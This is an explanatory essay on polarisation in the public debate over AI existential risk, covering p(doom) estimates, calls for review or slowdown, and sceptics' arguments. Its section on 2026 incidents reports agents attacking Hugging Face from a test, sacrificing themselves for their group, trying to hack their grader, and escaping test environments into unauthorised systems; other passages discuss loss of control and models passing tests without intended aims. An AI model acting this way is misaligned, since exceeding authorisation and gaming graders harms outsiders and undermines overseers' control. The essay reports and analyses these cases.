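# Polarisation in the public debate about AI risk, and how calls for precautionary review are read

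## What a warning, a forecast and a review each claim

Researchers, academics, investors and politicians publicly debate whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe or irreversible harm to humanity, and what governments and companies should do while the answer is unknown. Much of this debate concerns statements such as "We cannot rule out that this system is dangerous, so it should be examined."

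When someone says that an AI system should be examined because they can't rule out that it is dangerous, people interpret this in different ways. Taken literally, it means that the speaker does not know whether the system is dangerous and would like to find out. Many listeners hear a forecast, because people rarely say that they can't rule something out unless they think it fairly likely. Others hear a demand to stop, because an examination with no end date, run by people who are already worried, looks to them like a halt.

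Readers can also come away too reassured. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that hedged wording makes readers anchor on the lowest number given. The commenter cited a 2019 draft by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led a team at OpenAI. Its wording led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent AI takeover was fairly unlikely.

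### What would count against each claim

A warning says that some harm is possible and serious enough to deserve attention. It carries no probability. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported one from Christiano, who now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." That gives a kind of harm and a rough period, and leaves the odds open. To refute a warning, a critic has to show that the path to the harm is closed, perhaps because the system lacks an ability that the harm requires. Pointing out that nothing has happened yet doesn't do it. (A warning that names no path at all gives a critic nothing to refute, which is a fair complaint against some of them.)

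A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is to happen by a stated date. Even with a date and a probability, a single forecast of a rare event is very hard to test. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2036 and another gives 1%. If none happens, the first had given that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so the result favours the second forecast by a factor of only 1.1. And if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Evidence against such a forecast has to come from the forecaster's record on questions that do resolve, or from the failure of earlier steps on which the forecast depends.

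A precautionary review examines a possible harm before there is proof of it, and people use the result to decide whether to do anything further. A call for a review is a proposal, so the arguments against it differ from those against a warning or a forecast. A critic can argue that no available test would detect the danger, that developers would carry on regardless of the result, or that the review costs more than it is likely to save.

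Showing that a harm is improbable is not enough to dismiss a risk, because severity matters too. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) start from the risk manager's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with its consequence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the same distinction to loss of human control over AI, on the grounds that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

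Still, a call for review is not entirely free of forecasting. There are endlessly many harms that nobody can strictly rule out, and nobody proposes to examine them all. Whoever asks for this particular review must think the probability lies above some floor. A rough sum shows where. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* its size, *c* the cost of the review, and *q* the chance that the review catches a real danger in time for someone to prevent it. Leaving false alarms aside, the review is worth its cost if

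*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, or in other words *p* > *c* / (*q* × *L*).

When *L* is the extinction of humanity, the floor is very low. Supporters of review see this as the strength of their case, while critics see it as the flaw, because the same calculation would justify reviewing almost anything if the story about it were frightening enough. Much then depends on *q*, which people arguing about doom seldom discuss.

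### From a study to a ban

Listeners who hear "stop" are sometimes right, because people with the same worry ask for very different things.

| Request | What it asks for | Can developers carry on meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Researchers look into the question | Yes |
| Test and disclose | Developers test for named dangers and publish the results | Yes |
| Outside audit | Independent examiners check the system and the company's claims about it | Yes |
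| Conditional delay | Developers hold a release or a training run until it passes a stated check | Only up to the check |
| Pause | Developers stop a whole class of work for a time, or until rules exist | No |
| Ban | Nobody builds the thing | No |

A study, a test, an audit and a conditional delay can all be precautionary reviews, provided that someone will act on the result. A pause qualifies only if a finding can end it. A ban does not qualify, because the decision has already been made. Starting with the conditional delay, the burden of proof moves from worried outsiders, who had to produce evidence of danger, to the developer, who has to produce evidence of safety. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether to require a conditional delay.

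Allies also differ over what to ask for. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes a conference in Washington in September 2026 that brought together Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump. Sanders called for an immediate pause until scientists establish clear safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans in all domains) and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator, and China cut off from American AI technology. Neither man asked for a precautionary review in the strict sense, though Sanders's pause comes close because it would end once the safety rules were established.

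Someone can take a danger seriously without accepting the stronger requests. Sætra and Danaher explain that once risk managers recognise a risk, they can tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. A company could accept the 2023 open statement on extinction risk and still decide to tolerate the risk for now. Any real review could end in a decision to go ahead, and a critic who suspects a disguised ban can reasonably ask what finding would lead to that decision.

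### Existential catastrophe and p(doom)

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. "Catastrophe" alone often means something much less severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts estimated at least a 10% probability of harm on that scale within five years if present trends continue. Readers who take "catastrophe" to mean extinction would misunderstand an accurate headline about a 10% chance of AI catastrophe.

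"Loss of control" also covers a wide range of outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes human extinction among the hypothesised outcomes but adds that the consequences need not be catastrophic. It draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

A p(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for arriving at one. Each figure combines guesses about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope. People still compare the figures on a single scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which calls them "guesstimates", lists figures from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Christiano and the deep-learning pioneer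 Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both long warned of disaster.

Christiano and Hinton, the pair in the middle, do not really share a position. In 2023 Christiano gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in those same ten years, and this is his only figure near 50%. He added that his numbers change from day to day. In 2024 Hinton put his independent impression above 50% and his all-things-considered estimate at 10 to 20%. Which of Hinton's figures counts as his p(doom) depends on what the person quoting him wants to know.

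Dates and conditions do as much damage to comparisons. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an essay sceptical of the warnings, collects three estimates from AI researchers that circulated after a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI act as people intend), gave more than 10% for extinction within the next decade.
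- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50%, with no date in the statement that Klainerman cites.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, on condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

At a constant yearly risk, Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% in three years is about 33% a year, roughly thirty times as high. But Williams's figure assumes no slowdown, so his overall estimate could be lower. Suppose he thought a slowdown was as likely as not and would cut the risk to 10%. His overall figure would then be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. If he thought the chance of a slowdown was four in five, it would be 22%. Readers can't tell from the 70% alone which of these he believes. Irving's 50% can't be converted to a yearly risk without a date.

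Surveys avoid part of this problem by putting the same words to everyone. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One version of their question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the survey ran again in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The article stresses that the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so these figures are not estimates of extinction alone.

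*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to that one question ranged from 0% to 100%, even though the wording was the same, so mismatched definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Who is asked also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event was asked an almost identical question, and the median answer beforehand was in the 40 to 60% band, compared with the researchers' 5%. However, the audience had chosen to come, the question included an extra word ("unimpeded"), respondents picked from bands, and more than two years had passed, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of any one of these differences.

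AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods calls the figures rough estimates. It argues that they make a case for serious investigation because they show that the researchers surveyed are not confident of safety. Here the forecast is a reason for a review, and the argument would still hold if the true median were half as large.

### Polarised in what sense

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' opinions on a question, so answers ranging from 0% to 100% show disagreement but not necessarily polarisation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides an example from a survey of 111 AI experts, who rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers,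 most of whom came through a single fellowship, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other group, whatever its opinions. Two remarks from the AI debate criticise a group without disputing how likely the harm it warns about is. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Sætra and Danaher quote, has accused people who warn of existential risk of "ridiculous distraction tactics". In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", aimed at a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work.

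Sorting into camps means that people's answers to separate questions are correlated, so that one answer predicts the rest. It can increase while nobody's opinion becomes more extreme. Field found two such clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted highly capable AI sooner. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and put more weight on precaution. However, Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and with a correlation that modest, many people hold some beliefs from each cluster.

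### The labels and who uses them

"Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. Opponents apply it loosely, often to effective altruists as a group, regardless of what probability, if any, each person has given. An accelerationist holds that AI should be developed faster and with few restrictions. Some proudly call themselves "effective accelerationists" or "e/acc", but Field lists "accelerationist" beside "doomer" as an example of tribal name-calling.

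Texas Public Radio uses "safetyist" for researchers and advocates, including Hinton, who worry about catastrophic outcomes and publicly call for regulation. "AI ethics" refers to people who want attention on harms that AI already causes, such as biased software and mass surveillance. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is a prominent member of this group. The "normal technology" group rejects both utopian and dystopian accounts of AI.

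These groups are hard to arrange along a line from alarm to dismissal. The ethics camp rejects talk of extinction, as accelerationists do, but wants companies held to account, as safetyists do. Sætra and Danaher call the split between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" arbitrary, and mention algorithm audits as something both camps might support.

People on the same side may share little besides their conclusion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who played down existential risk from AI by arguing that other catastrophic threats outweigh it, and four who did so by arguing that fear of doom brings harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns. Two more rejected giving doom a probability at all. Evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to control might sway the first five, but it would have much less effect on someone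 who objects to the restrictions.

The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" leave out people who think the alarm about AI is exaggerated but still want researchers to take the danger seriously. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. On average, industry respondents leaned towards agreeing with both.

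## The view that the danger already justifies slowing down

People who want an immediate slowdown in AI development disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. But they share the argument that companies are making AI systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that nobody could correct the worst kind of mistake after it happened.

### The argument

A modern AI model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Nobody can yet reliably tell a model's aims from those numbers. Tests help only partly, because a model that has merely learned which behaviour scores well can pass the same tests as one with the aims its makers intended. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Evan Hubinger,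 who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to".

At the launch of OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that as models improve, it gets harder to understand exactly what they can do (Bensinger and Seetharaman, *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, 2026). Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic, told Bensinger and Seetharaman that there was no way to oversee AI systems at the scale at which companies train them, and that problems would soon arrive too fast for anyone to see and fix.

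AI has also begun to help build AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes it as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years at Anthropic, where he is chief executive. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds its own, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future. Each generation would then speed up work on the next, while the people checking the results still worked at human speed. They could have AI do the checking too, but only if they already trusted it.

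The last part of the argument is that some failures may be irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail in small ways and repairing it, which works only if someone can still make the repairs. If an AI system could stop people from correcting it, they might be unable to recover from even the first failure of that kind. Supporters conclude that the safety work has to come before the capability.

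Many people who hold this view say the danger doesn't have to be close. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews, published in December 2025, with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. In them, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that human-level AI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough to have many people working on the problem. Her point supports more safety research, but justifying a slowdown now requires the further claim that safety research won't catch up at the present pace.

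### Near certainty, one in ten, and no number

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold the most extreme version of this view. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", according to the thesis quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. They are nearly certain that everyone would die if someone built such a system, but their claim does not depend on knowing when that would happen. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they see losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

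People who hold this view argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than craft them, so the systems end up with drives that nobody chose. They believe a superintelligence acting on those drives would have no particular reason to keep humans alive, and that humans could not stop it.

Critics doubt that such a chain can carry near certainty, since five steps that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all holding. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that if loss of control is the default, the calculation should be applied to humanity's survival instead, because survival then requires several things to go right. Which calculation is correct depends on whether that default holds, and reviewers found the book weakest on this point. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of premises that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain and thought the book less coherent than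 their earlier writing. Kraus (2025) stated his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own critics say that their work will destroy the world, called the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom but said that it lacks the evidence its title promises.

Amodei objects more specifically that the near-certain case rests on a hidden assumption that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of his January 2026 essay, replied that this is a carefully argued conclusion rather than an assumption. If so, the dispute is about whether the argument works, and today's models, which show a mix of tendencies, are only weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

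Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's all-things-considered estimate both start at about 10% and leave survival as the more likely outcome, so the two men can argue that the chance of AI killing everyone is too high to accept without having to defend the claim that it will happen. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* includes two qualifications that headlines dropped: Hubinger was giving a personal view, and he said that the risk from models available today remains low.

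Others argue without giving a probability. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks the right choices can make it very small. Marcus Williams of OpenAI partly accounts for this by making his 70% estimate conditional, but to complete the argument he would need a second estimate for a world that does slow down.

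### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei came to this position late. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was still criticising what he called "doomerism" for exaggerated language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, though he also thought real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. It came with a legislative proposal on testing models. On 12 September he asked for slower progress.

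Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was playing a growing role in building the next generation of AI. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In 2023, he explains, he saw little sense in a slowdown because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying the risks with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

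His plan, whose name echoes a July open letter by AI company staff, has three steps.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | An outside team gets ongoing, employee-like access to a company, checks its training processes as well as its finished models, and reports incidents | Each company for itself |
| Democratic coordination | AI companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | The industry, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult |
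| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance | Governments, including China's |

Although the essay called for a slowdown, the only step Anthropic committed to unconditionally in September was the first, an outside audit by embedded evaluators. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because no company will hold back for long if it can't check that its rivals are doing the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and promised to let evaluators in as well.

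The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asked who would choose these evaluators, and objected to companies judging risks they profit from. By December, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* was complaining that the laboratories had let evaluators in without giving them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

In a follow-up essay in November, Amodei went beyond review and proposed that legislation include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version on its own.

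Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. In his group's model, the 60-to-90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, provided that Anthropic keeps to it throughout the acceleration. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues gains only two or three days. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, they fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

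### What the agents did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Amodei describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificing themselves for the success of the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. Other laboratories had milder cases. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in which its Claude models got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Bensinger and Seetharaman report that in most of the cases disclosed by mid-September, the intrusions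 had happened months earlier without the companies' knowledge.

These incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed what their developers authorised, that this can harm outsiders, and that developers may not notice. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei acknowledges. Anthropic had deliberately run its models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and badly configured environments contributed. None of these accounts establishes that an agent had a lasting aim beyond its task, or that people could not shut it down.

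The incidents also fit more than one explanation. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions both an uncontrollable technology and ordinary negligence across the industry. If such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, someone who began by putting the chance of extinction at 10% should raise it to about 18%. If careless testing would have produced the incidents in either world, the estimate should hardly change.

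But negligence is not very reassuring. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic admitted its checks had struggled to keep up with how fast it was creating new test environments. If competition makes even a safety-minded company careless, preventing that carelessness is one purpose of a slowdown.

### From misbehaviour to loss of control

An agent that breaks into a server during a test is still far from being a system that humanity cannot stop. To become one, it would have to keep misbehaving in ordinary use with the safeguards on, and do so for some aim that outlasts the task. It would also have to be capable enough to permanently defeat the people responding to it. The 2026 incidents mainly provide evidence about the first condition, and that evidence is imperfect because the safeguards were off in some of them.

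Amodei replies that he fears a more capable swarm, even one that behaved no worse than the one in July, could take over the internet within six to twelve months through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would meet the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe used in the expert study of 24 AI risks, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. Amodei says the damage could keep growing as AI becomes more powerful, but this is an extrapolation that assumes defences and alignment do not improve as quickly.

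Supporters also say that critics are asking for evidence that can only arrive too late. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to see an actual loss of control first, but supporters still need to say which earlier observations would change their minds. If misbehaviour in a test counts as a warning and good behaviour counts as possible deception, no test result can reassure them. They could name, for example, methods that reliably detect aims researchers have deliberately planted in a model, or several generations of agents that stay within their authority with the safeguards off. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* found no explanation of how he would discover this.

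### Numbers that rest on judgement

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger's figure because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold says most people who hear "10%" from a senior alignment researcher assume it is an expert estimate in the ordinary sense. The criticism is right about what kind of number this is, since a figure like this reflects how worried an informed person is.

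The exact figure seems to matter even when the stakes are this high, though some supporters say it doesn't. A rough calculation can count only the 8 billion or so people alive now, about 60 million of whom die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

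For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a year of delay is justified if it removes a twenty-fifth of that risk, which is easy to believe if researchers use the year well. For someone who puts it at 1%, the delay has to remove two-fifths. At 0.1%, no delay is justified, because even removing the entire risk wouldn't make up for the harm of waiting. If future generations are counted, the delay needs to remove far less risk. Amodei feels the harm of waiting personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

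The sum also shows that a high p(doom) justifies a delay only if the delay lowers the risk enough. Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the risk only from 99% to 98.9% gains too little from it, which helps explain why people who are nearly certain of doom ask for a halt instead. If slowing down mainly gives the lead to a less careful developer, it raises the risk, and no estimate of doom, however high, can justify it.

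### Why a review alone seems too little

Most people in this camp want reviews. Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but he thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that decisions to block a model will be contested judgement calls. He also believes that learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, and a company would still need that time after a review showed it wasn't ready.

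*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, but that this doesn't make the tests binding. A company could also write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Competition makes this worse. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September dispute, said that researchers see the hazards but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not call the companies' safety work fake, but an alarming finding adds little to what these researchers already know.

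People in this camp disagree sharply about how much slowing is enough. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If talks fail and China is determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He multiplies Anthropic's 14 days by six further generations of models and gets 84 days of extra life.

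Häggström wants companies to stop even if their rivals don't. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this, but Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, one company stops its capability research on terms it defines itself and moves the staff to alignment and products. If the others don't follow, it resumes training. This partly addresses the worry about losing the lead, though rivals can still gain ground during the pause.

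### Why they talk about extinction in public

People who hold this view lose credibility when they talk about extinction. Amodei says that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture regulators. Disappointing products also damage their credibility. After OpenAI's GPT-5 let many people down in August 2025, two White House advisers declared the doomers wrong. Obsolete reports that most of the people interviewed that year expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had before, but were no less worried about what would happen when those systems arrived.

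The simplest reason some AI researchers keep warning about human extinction is that they believe AI could cause it. Hubinger's post says that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. If he mentioned only cyberattacks and lost jobs, he would be leaving out his main concern, and a government would struggle to weigh a risk that the people closest to it chose not to mention.

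MIRI and incrementalists also disagree about tactics. According to Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, incrementalists prefer a moderate message because it keeps academics, companies and officials willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully hedged statements and might act on a plain one. Alexander observes that each side sincerely holds its view and also thinks its own message is better publicity. MIRI (2025) reports that millions of people have seen interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares, and that the book became a bestseller. This is evidence that the blunt message reached people, but it doesn't show how many it persuaded or put off.

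## The view that the warnings are exaggerated or serve an agenda

People doubt the warnings about AI for four different reasons. Some think the warnings rest on a mistaken view of what intelligence can do. Others think that people panic over every new technology, that AI companies profit from fear, or that effective altruists are using that fear to take control of AI.

Speakers often combine these arguments. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, an hour of his talk show, Erickson calls AI a maths equation rather than a god and says fear kept America from building nuclear plants. He also accuses Anthropic of wanting Washington to freeze its competitors, and he attacks effective altruism. A listener could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. The charges against Anthropic and effective altruism, even if true, would not make a catastrophe less likely.

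### What intelligence can and cannot do

Many warnings assume that once an AI overtook people at AI research, it would soon overtake them at everything else. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more of. Skill at one kind of problem doesn't supply the knowledge that another kind requires, and people often get that knowledge only by trying things out in the world, which takes time. He also sees no reason why a clever machine would want to dominate anyone. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of doom close to zero, agrees about dominance and doubts that language models alone will ever reach human-level intelligence.

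Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor developed a fuller version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change a great deal, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. But they reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In their outline, which Stephens quotes in a post with the same title as the paper, they call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

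Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build it into a product, such as an editor that writes code. People then try the product and eventually adapt to it. These stages run on different timescales, so a sudden advance in the laboratory may take many years to change the economy.

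Bottlenecks can limit how much AI speeds up a project. As a rough example, suppose 80% of a project's time is spent thinking, which AI makes 100 times faster, and the other 20% is spent waiting for experiments, permits and other people. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of its former time, so it goes a little under five times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would go only five times as fast.

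Someone who fears AI can reply that five times as fast is still alarming. A better reply is that these bottlenecks mostly slow down useful AI, because customers have to trust a product and reorganise around it, whereas a harmful agent doesn't need customers. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face without anyone there adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the damage still depends on how well people defend their systems, which is why they emphasise resilience so much. The disagreement is then about whether an AI could do irreversible harm without passing through any slow step. Attacks on software come close to that, but anything that requires new factories or laboratory work does not.

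oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to the same wish. But this is an argument about readers' motives, and it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

Earlier sceptics often based their arguments on how limited AI was at the time. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many of these arguments to rebut them, including claims that superintelligence was hundreds or thousands of years away. In a 2015 interview it cites, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared safety work to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Researchers in 2026 can study agents that break out of their tests, and Big Technology reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that improves itself. In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions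 to what Zvi's *AI #189* counts as 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, though the company cautioned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Some people dismissed the warnings after GPT-5 because progress seemed to have stalled, and that argument no longer holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology does not depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who came round to the view out of disappointment with GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood the argument. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it. The view needs some other test, and Narayanan supplied one in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he considers the framework correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

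The key evidence is therefore whether AI can do AI research. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists one from August 2026 titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. It is based on two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and the next generation of models could overturn the findings, but the studies test the assumption on which the fastest scenarios depend.

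The writer Cal Newport argues more bluntly, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence because nobody has any idea how. His argument is less reassuring given that developers did not need to understand today's models before building them, because training produces abilities that nobody designed. Newport himself acknowledges in the title that the attempt could cause harm even if it fails.

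People who make the technical argument can accept a good deal of precautionary review. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay made reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a nonprofit that will gather evidence on recursive self-improvement, how fast AI spreads and what slows it. They want alignment to be only one of a broad set of defences. They are warier of emergency powers, and their May 2026 essay on extraordinary government intervention urges readers not to skip the hard work of ordinary governance. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on harms from existing AI, such as deepfakes.

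### Earlier panics and the cost of caution

A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) begins its account of the AI panic in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared a chatbot sentient. In early 2023 a *New York Times* columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, which became known as the "Sydney tried to break up my marriage" story. Open letters about extinction followed that spring, and news outlets competed for the most outlandish headline. The paper lists signs that a writer has given in to panic: talk of end times, repeated allusions to *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and no discussion of the downsides of those controls.

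*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that companies and commentators keep telling frightening stories about AI because these draw larger audiences than happy ones. If that is right, the warnings would be prominent whether or not the danger was real, so their prominence is very little evidence either way.

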